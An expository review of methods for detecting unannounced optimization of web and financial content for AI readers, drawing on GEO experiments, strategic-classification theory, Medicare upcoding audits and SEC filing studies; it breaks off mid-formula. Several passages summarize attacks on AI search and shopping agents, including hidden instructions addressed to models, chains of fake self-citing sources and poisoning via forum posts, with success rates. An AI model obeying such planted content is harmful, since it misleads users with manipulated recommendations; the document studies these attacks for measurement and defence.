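# Detecting unannounced optimization of content for AI readers from observational data

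## Writing for AI readers, and why it is hard to see

In late 2024 Stacy Simpson, the chief marketing officer of Athenahealth, which sells software and services to health care providers, started asking ChatGPT and other chatbots about her company. The chatbots lacked information about some of its products, failed to name it as an option, and took details from software websites that nobody had updated in years. In response, Athenahealth published 250,000 words over six months aimed at "educating" the chatbots. It also cleaned up its old pages, because a chatbot may repeat something that was already wrong ten years ago. Simpson gave these details in an interview with the New York Times, carried in The Star's *Chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo* (2026).

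Without that interview, an outsider would have little evidence that the company was writing for AI readers. A visitor to its website would find many detailed pages about health care software, much like those a conscientious company might publish for its customers anyway.

An AI reader is any automated system that reads text and acts on it, such as a chatbot with web search or a program that scores the tone of company reports for a trading firm. Adaptation is a change someone makes to content because AI readers will process it. It can be harmless, such as a cleaner table, or manipulative. Adaptation is diffuse when many actors decide on it independently, and unannounced when they do not tell the people who read the result. Observational data are records of what people did of their own accord, such as archived pages, forum posts and server logs, rather than data from an experiment, where a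 researcher decides who changes what.

Most publishers have no particular reason to announce that they have tidied a table, and manipulators have good reason to keep their changes quiet. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, said that sellers of peptides and hormones were covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick the posts up. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects. Several online communities reported similar targeting after Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) released an early version of their work, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement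 Is Hard*), so disclosing such attempts can also lead to a penalty.

### Written with AI, written for AI, written for everyone else

People easily confuse text written for AI with text written with AI. A person can optimize a page for chatbots by hand, and a language model can write a page that nobody has optimized for anything. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors of optimized pages on this distinction. For each of 400 search queries, the test includes three versions of a page that count as unoptimized: the original, which a human wrote before October 2022, a copy with grammar and phrasing polished by a language model, and an article that a model wrote from a summary of the original. The optimized pages start from both human and AI text, so a detector that only recognizes AI prose will flag some unoptimized pages and miss some optimized ones.

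Search engine optimization (SEO), the decades-old practice of getting pages to rank well in ordinary search results, is harder to separate from writing for AI readers. Google publishes separate guides on using generative AI to write web pages, optimizing for AI search, and ordinary SEO. But marketers mostly still call their AI search work SEO (Libert, *AI search is here, but marketers still call it SEO*, 2026), and the same person may optimize for both kinds of search in one edit.

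Human readers like many of the same things AI readers do. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, classify optimization strategies by where an edit falls, what operation it performs and which cue it targets, and note that one operation can serve different cues. An added citation may be there to make a page look authoritative or to support a particular claim, and it also helps a person who wants to check that claim. An outsider who sees the citation has to guess its purpose, and usually can't tell from a single page whether the guess is right.

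### What generative engine optimization is supposed to pay

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing or placing web content so that AI search systems and chatbots cite or recommend it. An ordinary search engine returns a list of links, and a publisher wants to be near the top. A chatbot with web search merges several pages into one answer. A page may supply half of that answer or none, and the user may never click through to any site. A business that depends on being found online may therefore not reach the user at all if the answer leaves it out.

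In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice and ran the founding experiment. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model current at the time, answer each query with citations, using the top five Google results. A language model then edited one of the five pages, picked at random, in one of nine ways. Some edits added quotations, statistics or citations, others made the prose more fluent or authoritative, and one added keywords from the query, an old SEO technique. The main measure was the share of the answer's words credited to the edited page, with earlier sentences counting for more.

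Unedited pages averaged a share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%, which is the source of the often-repeated "up to 40%". Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%, one of the few places where SEO and GEO visibly differ. Some of the edits were small. One added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a sentence about robots disrupting work, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

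The five pages' shares add up to 100%, so one page can gain share only if at least one other loses it. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the share of the page that Google had ranked fifth rose by 115.1%, and the top page's share fell by 30.3%.

The headline figure has not aged well. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies that appeared between November 2023 and July 2026 and rejected the 40% as a general claim. In the 2023 experiment the five pages were already in front of the model. On the open web a page has to get there, and Martinez writes its chance of a citation as a product:

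chance of citation = chance that the system searches the web × chance that it retrieves the page if it searches × chance that it cites the page once retrieved

Aggarwal and colleagues measured an effect only at the last step. The first step can also fail. In one study that Martinez cites, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. An edit can backfire at the second step. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticized earlier tests for assuming that the edited page stays in the model's view, and introduced a test environment that restores the retrieval steps. According to Martinez, optimizing the body text in that environment made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results, and final citations fell by 6%. Martinez also relies on C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant improvement, and in which gains shrank as more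 pages adopted the same method. The 2023 method also did little to ensure that an added statistic was true.

Some of it holds up. Martinez finds strong support for relevance to the question and for a high position among the retrieved pages, and moderate support for facts that a model can easily extract, such as figures, definitions and comparisons. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result. It examined 15 page features in ChatGPT's web search and found the strongest boosts for evidence-like content.

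GEO may be common even if the evidence that it works is weak, because publishers will adapt if they believe it works. Evertune, a startup that tracks what chatbots say about brands, told the Times that it had more than 200 clients, and that one luxury fashion brand had gone from five pieces of content a month to around 100. An observer who looked only for rising traffic would miss everyone who tried GEO and gained nothing.

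### The basic tools

Simpson said that chatbots were more likely to cite Athenahealth than a year earlier. The 250,000 words may have caused this, but the chatbots and the number of people using them also changed over the year. To credit the words, we would need to know what would have happened without them, which is called the counterfactual. For adaptation, the counterfactual is what the same content would have looked like without AI readers. Nobody can observe that, so any estimate of adaptation depends on finding a reasonable substitute for it.

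The usual stand-in is a comparison group of similar writers or pages that the supposed cause affected less or not at all. Martinez describes a study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki of a website that had optimized some of its pages for AI answers. Visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold overall, but visits to the unoptimized pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT itself grew. A model that allowed for this growth still estimated that the optimization multiplied visits by 1.82, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 2.54.

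The study then ran a placebo test based on timing, which looks for an effect where there should be none. The result was p = 0.16. Taken at face value, this means an apparent effect that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Martinez calls the finding suggestive, which seems right for a single website. A similar check uses a placebo outcome, a quantity that should not change if the proposed explanation is right. For example, suppose that pages gain statistics and the proposed cause is chatbots that read only text. Those chatbots have no use for extra photographs, so if photographs increased just as fast, a general redesign would be the better guess.

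A detector is a program that sorts pages into optimized and unoptimized. Recall is the share of optimized pages that it correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unoptimized pages that it wrongly flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags every page has perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 100%. Prevalence is the true share of optimized pages in a defined population, which can differ greatly from the share that a detector flags. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 pages are optimized and a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. It flags 45 optimized pages and 95 unoptimized ones, or 14% of all pages, although only 5% are optimized. For the same reason, the 8.9% of pages in search results that Chu and colleagues flagged may differ from the true prevalence.

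### What a convincing finding needs

A persuasive case that writers have adapted to AI readers has four links:

1. The writers are exposed to AI readers, meaning that such systems make up much of their audience or that the writers stand to gain from them.
2. The feature that changed is one that those AI readers reward, or that writers have reason to think they reward.
3. The change came at the right time, after the AI readers arrived or after writers learned what they favor.
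4. A comparison rules out other causes, typically because less exposed writers, subject to the same fashions and the same tools, changed less.

Suppose travel websites carry more statistics in 2026 than they did in 2022. The second link seems sound, given the experiments above. Exposure is plausible but needs to be measured, and it varies considerably between kinds of text. For instance, machines download some companies' regulatory filings far more often than others', and researchers can use that difference to make comparisons.

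Chu and colleagues chose October 2022 as their cutoff because it precedes the release of ChatGPT and the formal introduction of GEO. That date would be far too late for financial text, since programs were scoring the tone of company reports well before then. ChatGPT was also a writing tool before it became a reader, so a jump in statistics after 2022 could mean that travel sites were writing for chatbots or that they were using chatbots to write. Only the fourth link, usually the hardest to get, can distinguish these explanations.

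The rewards for writing for AI readers also change over time, which can both hinder and help detection. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that citations of lists in which a company ranks its own product first fell by 38% in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. If publishers wrote such lists for AI readers, the lists should start to become less common some time after the citations fall, whereas publishers who wrote them for human shoppers have less reason to stop.

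### Why it matters whether anyone notices

An AI reader that does well on ordinary text may do badly on text adapted to sway it. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI shopping assistants 600 product requests, each with a packet of sources. They then rewrote one seller's page to promote a product that suited the request poorly, without changing the product or the other sources. With a truthful rewrite, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash placed the poor product in its top three recommendations in 4.6% of cases. Manipulative rewrites in the same template raised this to 72.6%. Rewriting alone did little harm. On another model, Google's Gemma 4, the rate was 3.4% with the truthful rewrite and 3.2% with the original page.

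Models differ widely in how often they recommend what planted pages promote. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 308 cases each and found rates from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both experiments supplied the manipulated page to the model, so they don't measure how often such pages turn up in real searches. Martinez found the same gap in the early GEO work.

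The type of manipulation also mattered. Hidden instructions addressed to the model succeeded 0.3% of the time on average across the 13 models. A chain of fake sources that cited one another succeeded 37.2% of the time, and it would be hard to spot because the pages would look like ordinary web pages to a casual visitor.

A developer could therefore measure an assistant's performance quite accurately on pages that nobody wrote for it and still be wrong about how it will do on today's web. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen et al.) calls for comparing AI systems on sources that someone has optimized to influence them. To make such a test realistic, its designers would need to know which adaptations publishers use and how common they are.

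## What the data can and cannot identify

To estimate how common an adaptation is, an observer needs some idea of what publishers would have written without AI readers. Researchers who study American health insurance face the same problem and have worked out much of the mathematics. The US government uses a public formula to pay private insurers more for sicker members, and relies on the insurers to report their members' illnesses. An insurer can earn more by reporting diagnoses its members don't have, an illegal practice called upcoding. An outsider can see how many diagnoses each insurer reports, but not how many are real.

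In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) asked whether such records can reveal which insurers inflate their reports the most. Their model also applies to a publisher deciding how many of its pages should carry statistics.

### A model of a writer who adapts

The model comes from strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory about people who change their behavior because an algorithm will judge it. Each actor chooses a rate d, such as the share of members it reports as diabetic or the share of its pages that carry statistics. It chooses the d that maximizes

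R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

- d* is the honest rate, meaning the rate the actor would show if nobody rewarded a higher one. For a publisher, this is the counterfactual without AI readers.
- R(d) is the reward for showing the rate d, such as payments from the government or citations by chatbots.
- c(d − d*) is the basic cost of departing from the honest rate. It is zero when d equals d*, and it grows faster and faster as d rises above d*.
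- λ (lambda) is a number of zero or more that multiplies this cost for a particular actor. An actor with a low λ inflates freely, and one with a high λ stays close to d*.
- Δ (delta) is the rate the actor ends up choosing, and the only one of these rates that an outsider observes.

The reward always rises with d, but never at an increasing pace. An actor therefore inflates its rate until the downside of a further increase would equal the added reward. The term "honest" comes from fraud detection and fits publishers less well, since a publisher can go far above its d* by adding statistics that are all true.

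*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) gives web publishers almost the same objective. A publisher's payoff is its share of the credit in an AI answer, minus λ times the distance between its original page and the page it publishes.

### Why λ has a floor but no ceiling

At the chosen rate, the slope of the reward equals λ times the slope of the cost. Writing R′ and c′ for the slopes gives

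λ = R′(Δ) / c′(Δ − d*)

An observer who knows both functions and sees Δ still has one equation with two unknowns, λ and d*, because d* could lie anywhere between zero and Δ. If d* is zero, all of Δ is inflation and λ is at its minimum, R′(Δ)/c′(Δ). If d* is just below Δ, almost none of Δ is inflation and λ can be arbitrarily large. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow λ to a range and more data of the same kind would not narrow it further.

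Chang and colleagues use a small example to show why the lower bound is a poor guide. In it, R(x) = x and c(x) = x². The slopes are then 1 and 2x, so an actor's observed rate is d* + 1/(2λ), and the lower bound on its λ is 1/(2Δ). Plan A has fairly healthy members and inflates a lot, while Plan B has sicker members and inflates little.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| λ (hidden) | 10 | 30 |
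| Honest rate d* (hidden) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Inflation, 1/(2λ) (hidden) | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Observed rate Δ | 0.10 | 0.137 |
| Lower bound on λ | 5 | 3.66 |

An auditor who went by the bounds would investigate Plan B, even though Plan A inflates three times as much. The bound depends only on the observed rate, so ranking insurers by it is the same as ranking them by how many diagnoses they report, which punishes insurers for having sick members. The equivalent mistake on the web would be to accuse a national statistics office of writing for chatbots because its pages are full of statistics.

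### Swapping the cases

Comparing the plans with the same members reveals Plan A's true position. Plan A would report a rate of 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 with Plan B's members, compared with Plan B's own 0.137. Plan B would report 0.067 with Plan A's members, compared with Plan A's own 0.10. Plan A is 3.3 percentage points higher in both cases. Chang and colleagues proved that, under the model's assumptions, when two actors face cases with the same d*, the one with the higher rate has the lower λ. The observer doesn't need to know d*, only that it is the same for both.

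The observer cannot see how Plan A would have handled Plan B's members, so they must estimate it. They fit a statistical model that predicts how likely each plan is to report diabetes in a person, given that person's recorded age, sex and earlier diagnoses. They then apply both plans' predictions to the same people and compare the averages. Doing this for every pair of plans produces a ranking. The estimates can be fairly rough, because an error changes the order of two plans only if it flips the sign of the difference between them.

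The comparison removes d*, but it also removes any inflation the two plans have in common. Plan A's rate of 0.17 and Plan B's rate of 0.137, for the same members, fit an honest rate of 0.12 with λ at 10 and 30, respectively. They fit an honest rate of 0.13 just as well, with λ at 12.5 and 75. They even fit an honest rate of zero, with λ at about 2.9 and 3.7, in which case every reported diagnosis is false. Plan A's inflation is 3.3 points higher than Plan B's in every case, but Plan B's inflation could be anything from almost nothing to its entire reported rate.

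A ranking of sites can show which ones adapt more to AI readers, but not how much they have all adapted. If every travel site added statistics to another tenth of its pages for chatbots, the differences between the sites would not change. Similarly, if a comparison group has also adapted, the comparison will understate the change.

### Invented insurers and real ones

Chang and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They created 20 insurers with different values of λ and gave each 500 patients, with a true diagnosis rate of around 5%. In most versions, insurers with a high λ had sicker patients, so an honest insurer could report a high rate. Chang and colleagues varied the size of this difference and counted how many of the five worst offenders each method caught for a given number of audits.

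When the patient groups differed greatly, auditing seven of the 20 insurers caught 86% of the worst offenders if a causal method chose the seven. This method fitted one prediction model to all the insurers and reweighted the patients to make the groups comparable. A standard anomaly detector, which flags records far from their nearest neighbors, caught 52%. Choosing seven insurers at random would catch 35% on average.

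When the patient groups differed most, ranking insurers by their raw rates did worse than picking at random, scoring 0.299 against 0.473 on average over all numbers of audits. When the groups did not differ, the causal method no longer beat the anomaly detector, scoring 0.614 against 0.648, though a different causal method scored 0.755. These results are close to a best case, because the data were invented to satisfy the method's assumptions.

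Anomaly detectors flag records that differ from the rest. Gamed records stand out only if gaming is rare or changes the records a lot, and often neither is true. Once most hotel websites have added a question-and-answer block for chatbots, a page without one is unusual. The neighbor-based detector did beat random picks, but mostly because it picked up the variation in yes-or-no decisions, which increases as the share of yeses rises toward one half. In effect, it partly ranked insurers by their raw rates, which works only if their patients are similar.

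The test on real data was much weaker. Chang and colleagues took 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over, and treated each state as one actor. They ranked the states by how often doctors diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, after adjusting for patients' demographics and 2018 diagnoses. They had no true ranking to check against, so they compared theirs with 104 statistics about health care in each state. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of upcoding. But the strongest correlation was only 0.294 (p = 0.036), and the other four had p-values above 0.05. Among 104 unrelated statistics, about five would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. States are also an odd choice of actor because they don't decide diagnoses.

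*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better comparison. The study followed 128,455 people who switched in 2019 from traditional Medicare, which the government runs, to a private insurer's contract. Their 2018 diagnoses were recorded before any private insurer could inflate them, so they give a common measure of health. The study compared contracts only within areas where people had the same choice of contracts, and ranked 427 contracts in total. In Los Angeles County, adjusted rates for one category of diabetes ranged from 13.0% to 18.0% across contracts.

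For all five conditions that Chang, Qiu and colleagues checked, patients in the higher-ranked contracts were less likely to receive the treatments their diagnoses call for. This would be expected if some of the diagnoses were false, but differences in medical care could also explain it. The researchers say their ranking does not measure the total amount of misreporting.

They also simulated how much an auditor would gain from a moderately inaccurate ranking. When rates averaged 10% and varied widely between contracts, auditing the top tenth of the ranking caught 83.6% of the misreporting. When rates averaged 30% and hardly varied, it caught less than 20%, where a random audit would catch 10%. Diffuse adaptation would be hard to study this way, because if most publishers adapt by similar amounts, a ranking of them will be of little use, however much they adapt.

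### Publishers are not insurers

The method requires every actor to face the same reward and the same cost. Insurers roughly do, because the government publishes one formula, and Chang and colleagues left out patients to whom a different formula applies. Publishers don't, because they write for several AI readers that favor different sources. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) analyzed 396,188 citations and found that 64% of ChatGPT's went to companies' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third-party sites. A company that wants ChatGPT to cite it therefore has reason to rework its own pages, while one that cares more about Gemini may do better to get mentioned on Reddit. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found an overlap of only 24% between the 100 websites that OpenAI's Search GPT cited most and the 100 that Google's AI Overviews cited most.

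The reward also depends on the page and on the competition. In *Think Before Writing* (2026), a set of common GEO edits raised the average visibility of human-written pages from 18.72% to 19.71% but lowered the visibility of pages written by a language model. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, start from the observation that the best way to rewrite a page changes as more competitors optimize theirs. Publishers may also never settle on a final version. Dekel and colleagues proved that if an AI system credits only the page closest to its answer, there are cases in which some publisher always has a reason to change its page again. The ranking method assumes that actors have found their best rate, give or take small errors, but a snapshot of the web could catch many of them halfway through a change.

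If publishers gain unequally from the same feature, the ranking can still show correctly who adapts more. A publisher that gains twice as much from each added statistic behaves just like one with half the λ, so a low λ might mean that the publisher has a lot to gain rather than few scruples. The problem is more serious when a feature helps with one AI reader and hurts with another, because publishers are then no longer optimizing for the same goal.

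The cases also have to be comparable. Once the observer has allowed for everything in the records, any remaining difference between two actors must come from adaptation. This is a strong assumption even for insurers, since a careful doctor finds more real illness than a careless one. It seems much stronger for web pages, where publishers choose their own topics. An observer can record a page's topic, length and date, but not the publisher's research budget or its editor's preference for tables.

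The most promising data are probably pages from many publishers about the same thing, such as ten reviews of one phone. A site's archived pages from before AI readers existed could then serve the same purpose as the 2018 diagnoses. But a site that has since started using AI writing tools would look as if it had adapted to AI readers.

Finally, the actors' cases must overlap, so that any actor could have received any kind of case. Travel sites don't review payroll software, and more data on travel sites won't show how they would review it. Chang, Qiu and colleagues dropped counties where they observed only one contract, and combined the local rankings using a statistical model designed for competitions in which not every competitor has faced every other. Web researchers could rank sites within subject areas and link the areas through sites that cover more than one, though there may be little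 data to link them. The median contract in the Medicare study had only 49 people in the data, and when the researchers resampled the data, the middle half of a typical contract's estimated ranks was between 41 and 112 places wide, out of 427.

### Gaming or improvement

Even if an observer knew exactly how far each publisher had moved from its d*, it would be unclear whether the pages had become better or worse. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by their causal effects, regardless of intent. Gaming raises an algorithm's score without changing the quality people care about, which the score is supposed to predict, while improvement raises both.

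One example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants hear about this and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the applicants improve, but if good engineers just tend to contribute more, the applicants are gaming the screen. Skill and contributions are correlated in both cases, so you can't tell from data on past applicants which one is true.

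Miller and colleagues then proved that clever design can't avoid this problem. Suppose a procedure could always find a scoring rule that leads people to improve, or report that no such rule exists. It could then be applied to two linked variables, such as contributions and skill, with skill as the quality to improve, contributions effortless to change, and everything else too hard to change. Finding a rule would mean that contributions cause skill, and reporting that none exists would mean that skill causes contributions. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every cause, which generally can't be learned from observational data alone. So a designer needs causal knowledge from another source, and so does an observer who wants to call a change gaming.

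Before anyone wrote for chatbots, pages with more statistics may well have been better researched. A publisher that adds statistics now may have done more research, or may just want chatbots to cite the page. The number of statistics per page rises equally in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Knowing whether an AI reader rewards something that itself makes a page better doesn't settle whether optimizing for that reader improves the page. Miller and colleagues show that a score based on a symptom of quality can still lead to improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom is to improve the quality itself. For example, citations don't make a page accurate, but a publisher that finds real sources easier to use than fake ones may end up with a more accurate page.

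Heavy adaptation can even make a judge more accurate. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that use only features that cause the outcome, such as income when a bank predicts loan repayment. Under certain assumptions, such a classifier can reach zero error once people adapt enough, because people who change their features to pass also become qualified.

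*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) shows how whoever runs an algorithm can learn about causes by trying a series of rules and observing how people respond. Google could do this with its AI answers, but an outsider can only wait for Google to change something, as it may have done when AI Overviews began citing fewer lists in which companies rank themselves first.

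Outsiders can estimate the amount of misreporting, not just a ranking, if they have data on what happens afterward. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, use the fact that a false report doesn't change later outcomes the way a real modification does. For example, suppose that in honest data, waterproofing prevents 20 complaints about wet feet per 1,000 pairs, whatever the boot. In today's listings, boots described as waterproof get only 15 fewer complaints per 1,000 pairs than similar boots without that description. If every waterproof boot is labeled as such, the share of waterproof labels that are false is (20 − 15)/20, or 25%.

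The method needs data from a time or place where no one had a reason to misreport, and the real effect must be the same there as in the data under study. Most web pages also have no obvious counterpart to the complaints. The method measures only falsehood, which is a small part of adaptation. A publisher that rebuilt every table on its site for chatbots but kept every number correct would have a misreporting rate of zero.

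## Comparing companies with many and few machine readers

Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them on a public website called EDGAR. For years, the SEC also published logs of the internet addresses that downloaded each report, something most websites don't do. Many trading firms have software that reads these reports, so outsiders could use the logs to estimate roughly what share of each company's readers were machines.

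Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used the logs to test whether companies with many machine readers avoid words that software counts as negative. Their main test was a difference-in-differences.

### Difference-in-differences in a small table

Suppose someone publishes a list of negative words, and trading firms start using it to score company reports. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many listed words appear per 1,000 words of text.

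| | Before the list | After the list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with many machine readers | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Companies with few machine readers | 18 | 17 | −1 |
| Difference | 2 | 0 | −2 |

After the list came out, both groups used the same number of listed words, so comparing only recent reports would show no difference. The heavily read companies used 3 fewer listed words than before, but the other companies also used 1 fewer, perhaps because business improved. Subtracting that 1 from the 3 gives the difference-in-differences estimate, a fall of 2.

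The estimate assumes that the heavily read companies would have gone from 20 to 19 without the list. This counterfactual comes from the parallel-trends assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels, because the subtraction removes any constant gap. Anything else that affects one group more than the other at around the same time biases the estimate.

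The result also depends on whether change is measured in words or percentages. If better business had cut listed words by 10% in both groups, the counts would have fallen by 2.0 and 1.8 words, and the method would show a 0.2-word effect that the list did not cause.

### Counting the machines

Cao and colleagues treated an internet address as a machine on any day when it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies. Visitors identified in the logs as web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) also counted as machines. To calculate a company's exposure score, they counted machine downloads in the first seven days after each report appeared, averaged these counts over roughly the previous year's reports, and took the logarithm. The score uses only earlier reports, so a new report's wording can't affect it.

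Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports grew from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. Some of these machines belong to people who don't trade on the reports, and Cao and colleagues call their count an upper bound on machine readership. They matched the busiest addresses to large investors and found that five of the top ten were hedge funds that trade using quantitative models, led by Renaissance Technologies with 536,753 downloads. But the top 20 investors together made only about 2.5 million downloads from 2004 to 2016, less than 2% of the number machines made in 2016 alone. Most machine downloads came from other sources, perhaps data vendors, search engines or academics.

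Trading speed gives better support for the measure. Cao and colleagues timed the first trade after each report that would have been profitable given the price 15 minutes after the report appeared. This trade came 13 to 22 seconds sooner when machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, after allowing for how heavily the stock normally trades. (A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.)

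Companies also need some idea of who reads their filings. The SEC released its logs with a delay of about six months, but companies may also learn about their investors' technology elsewhere, for instance from their investor relations staff. Using downloads from a year earlier gave similar results.

### A new word list and an old one

The dated event is a 2011 paper by the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, which came with a list of words that are negative in financial writing. Researchers and practitioners had long used a general-purpose list from Harvard, but according to Loughran and McDonald, almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", usually aren't negative in finance. Their list became a leading one for software that scores the sentiment of company reports.

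Cao and colleagues predicted that companies with many machine readers would cut words on the new list after 2011, but not words on the Harvard list, which serves as the placebo outcome. They left out reports from 2011 itself and estimated this equation:

negative words = β₁ × (machine downloads × post) + β₂ × machine downloads + δ × other downloads + γ × controls + company effect + year effect + error

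- Negative words is the percentage of a report's words that appear on the list.
- Machine downloads is the exposure measure described above. It replaces the two groups in the small table with a sliding scale.
- Post is 1 for reports from 2012 onward and 0 for reports from 2010 and earlier.
- β₁ is the difference-in-differences estimate. It is negative if the link between more machine downloads and fewer negative words became stronger after 2011.
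- β₂ is the relationship between machine downloads and negative words before 2011.
- Other downloads counts the visitors that don't qualify as machines, and δ is their relationship with negative words.
- Controls are 11 company characteristics, including size, profitability, debt, stock turnover and the number of analysts who follow the company. γ stands for a separate coefficient on each.
- The company effect is a constant for each company, which removes lasting differences in style. A second version uses a constant for each industry instead.
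- The year effect removes changes that all companies share in a given year.
- The error is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The full dataset has 324,607 reports from 2004 to 2016, of which about 158,500 could be used to estimate this equation. The table expresses the estimates of β₁ as the change in words per 1,000 for a one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads.

| | Average per 1,000 words | Change after 2011, with industry effects | Change after 2011, with company effects |
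|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran–McDonald words | 16.3 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Harvard words | 40.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Loughran–McDonald minus Harvard | −24.1 | −1.3 | −1.4 |

Cao and colleagues report that the share of Loughran–McDonald words fell by 9 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about 5% of the average. In a 30,000-word report, this would be around 30 fewer words.

The Harvard words didn't fall, and with company effects they rose by more than chance would easily explain. Cao and colleagues suggest that managers were swapping words on one list for synonyms on the other. This is possible, but a change in the placebo can also mean that something else was affecting word choice. The rise in Harvard words also makes the gap between the lists look more impressive, since it accounts for over a third of the 1.4-word change in the last row.

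A one-standard-deviation increase is also large here, meaning almost six times as many machine downloads. Much of that spread comes from growth over the years, which the year effect removes. In Cao and colleagues' data, the year and the company characteristics together account for 92% of the variation in machine downloads, so the typical spread among similar companies reporting in the same year is only about 0.28 standard deviations. This corresponds to a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 listed words per 1,000, or less than 2% of the average. Even if the whole effect is real, a reader comparing two reports would not notice it.

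### Formatting, tone and voice

Some adaptation concerns format rather than wording. Cao and colleagues scored each report on five features:

- how easily software can separate its tables from its text
- how easily software can extract its numbers
- how clearly the code labels each table's headings, rows and cells
- whether the report contains everything it needs, without relying on external files
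- how many of its characters are standard ones.

A 2005 report from the restaurant chain Applebee's scored badly because it had a table without the code that marks tables and referred to more than ten external files. A 2012 report from the Bank of Hawaii scored well because its code marked every row and cell. The two reports look much alike in a web browser.

Reports scored 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher when machine downloads were one standard deviation higher. Downloads by everyone else were unrelated to the overall score, as you'd expect if companies were formatting for machines. Growth in a company's machine downloads also predicted large jumps in its score the following year. But this result isn't tied to a dated event. A company that buys new filing software would improve its tables regardless of who reads them, and such companies may also attract more machine readers.

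Loughran and McDonald also published lists of words about litigation ("claimant"), uncertainty ("approximate"), weak commitment ("possibly") and strong commitment ("always"). They found that investors reacted less well to reports with more words from several of these lists. After 2011, words in all four categories fell more at companies with more machine readers. For litigation words, the fall was 0.19 standard deviations. But more machine downloads already went with fewer weak-commitment words before 2011, which publication of the list can't explain. That earlier relationship was more than half as large as the additional change after 2011.

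Cao and colleagues also used open-source software to measure how positive and excited managers sounded in recordings of 43,462 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, from 2010 to 2016. Managers sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive at companies with one standard deviation more machine downloads, even after allowing for how far earnings beat or missed analysts' forecasts. They sounded only slightly more excited. This is again a correlation with no before-and-after comparison. The placebo test failed here, since managers sounded less positive at companies with more non-machine downloads, so the voice result would be weak evidence on its own.

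### What the later version added

Cao and colleagues added a second event and another way to measure exposure before they published the study in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023. A June 2022 draft gives the details.

The event is the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that accounts for how the words in a sentence relate to each other. A word counter may miss a synonym of a listed word, but BERT is less likely to. The SEC's download logs stop in 2017, so Cao and colleagues measured exposure by the share of a company's stock owned by investment firms that had posted AI-related jobs in the previous five years. They also used the share of people with information technology degrees in the states where a company's investors are headquartered. Most investors chose those locations before AI mattered to them, so a company's writing style can't have influenced the choice.

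A version of BERT trained on financial text then counted negative sentences in the section of each annual report where managers discuss the company's performance. From 2016 to 2019, negative sentences fell more at companies with more exposure by either measure. The evidence was moderate for the measure based on AI-equipped owners (t = −2.13, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance) and stronger for the degree-based measure (t = −3.61).

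A second date makes it harder to attribute the results to a coincidence in 2011. But the test leaves out 2018, so its "after" period is only 2019. The financial version of BERT dates from 2020, so no company could have tried out its 2019 report on that model. The SEC also adopted another rule on machine-readable reports in 2018. According to *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025), this rule put machine-readable tags inside the documents that people read, and companies had to comply in phases through 2021.

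The later version also asks which companies adapt most. Cao and colleagues use a model much like the insurance one, in which a company chooses how positively to slant its report. Its best choice is

slant = k × Σ₀ / [4 × c × (Σ₀ + Σ)]

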